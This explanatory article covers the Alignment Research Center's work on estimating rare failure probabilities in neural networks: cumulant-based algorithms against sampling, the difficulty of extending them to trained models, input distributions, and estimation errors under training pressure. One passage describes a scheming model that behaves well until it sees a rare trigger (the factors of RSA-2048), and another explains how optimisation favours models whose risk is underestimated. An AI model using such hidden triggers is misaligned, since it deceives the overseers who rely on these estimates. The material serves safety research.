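Researchers can choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network, but higher orders take much more computation. For example, a layer of 256 units has 65,536 pairs of units and about 17 million triples. Storing the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form makes the algorithm about n times faster.

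Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² multiplications in a network of width n, so the total grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the total for their compressed algorithm grows only as n/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, and small errors (ε² of order 1/n² or less). It does not guarantee that the algorithm needs fewer multiplications than sampling at any particular width.

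They therefore also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, their best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling when K was 4. However, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

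To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent, and sampling would need about 6 million runs to be as accurate. The algorithm beat all the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower than that.

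### From random to trained networks

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use them to train a network without any examples. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network with 16 units per layer, and the student had eight. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with comparable computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random.

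The same problem affects any use of the method on a trained model. In a wide random network, departures from a Gaussian are small and the low-order cumulants capture most of them. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the algorithm "advice" that identifies the important cumulants, and updating that advice at every training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

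Trained networks may also have structure that no algorithm can extract from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If training produced weights scrambled like this, analysing them would reveal no more than testing the network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts this point and proposes watching the structure form during training rather than looking for it afterwards. This is sensible for a developer who plans ahead, but it gives little help to anyone who has only the finished model.

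According to the same account, the group does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The closest attempt in *Competing with sampling* was for a network with one very wide hidden layer and only the output weights trained, and even for this network the solution was incomplete.

### The choice of inputs

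A model's probability of failure depends on the distribution of its inputs. For random networks the inputs are Gaussian by definition, but nobody has a formula for what users will type. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi imagines a model that fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation comes from how people write prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the weights might not reveal it.

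Matolcsi says the usual reply is that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, and that if the model has learned the correlation, an analysis of its weights should find it. He finds this reasonable, but says that after a year at the centre he still could not explain what it means for a model to "know" such a probability. He also doubts that a model knows anything about how often users will set off its random misbehaviour.

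*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues instead that learning the input distribution from samples is acceptable, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. Training may have shaped the model's weights to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive them. If the inputs come from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, for example, one can estimate the mean from samples and calculate the rest. The author adds that ARC has spent very little time on such problems. The argument assumes that nobody chooses inputs to make the model fail, but users who try to bypass its safeguards do.

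Wu and Hilton suggest another approach, which avoids having to predict real use. It combines a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability with a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident. Matolcsi objects that a scheming model could wait for a signal that would be extremely rare in any such distribution. In an example he credits to Paul Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factorised. A random guess at a factor would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so even an exact estimate of the danger would be too small to influence training. Matolcsi reports that the centre acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knew of no proposed solution.

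### Errors where they matter most

Estimates for the rarest events are the hardest to check. Wu and Hilton could compare their methods' estimates with the true probabilities only because they used very small models that they could run billions of times, and their events were single tokens. A dangerous plan might extend over thousands of tokens and involve tools or web pages outside the model. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could reliably estimate even how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write a long reply that ends in a death threat.

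Training a model to lower its estimated risk makes errors in the estimate more dangerous, because training favours models whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model are equally risky, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The version with the lowest estimate will usually appear more than 1,000 times safer than it is. Gradient descent searches far more thoroughly than a choice among 1,000 versions, so the estimator would have to stay accurate under much stronger selection.

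The Alignment Research Center intends to build an estimator that is robust to this kind of pressure, and believes this requires watching the training process. Its result on random networks does not test this robustness, because nobody selected the weights to make the estimate wrong.
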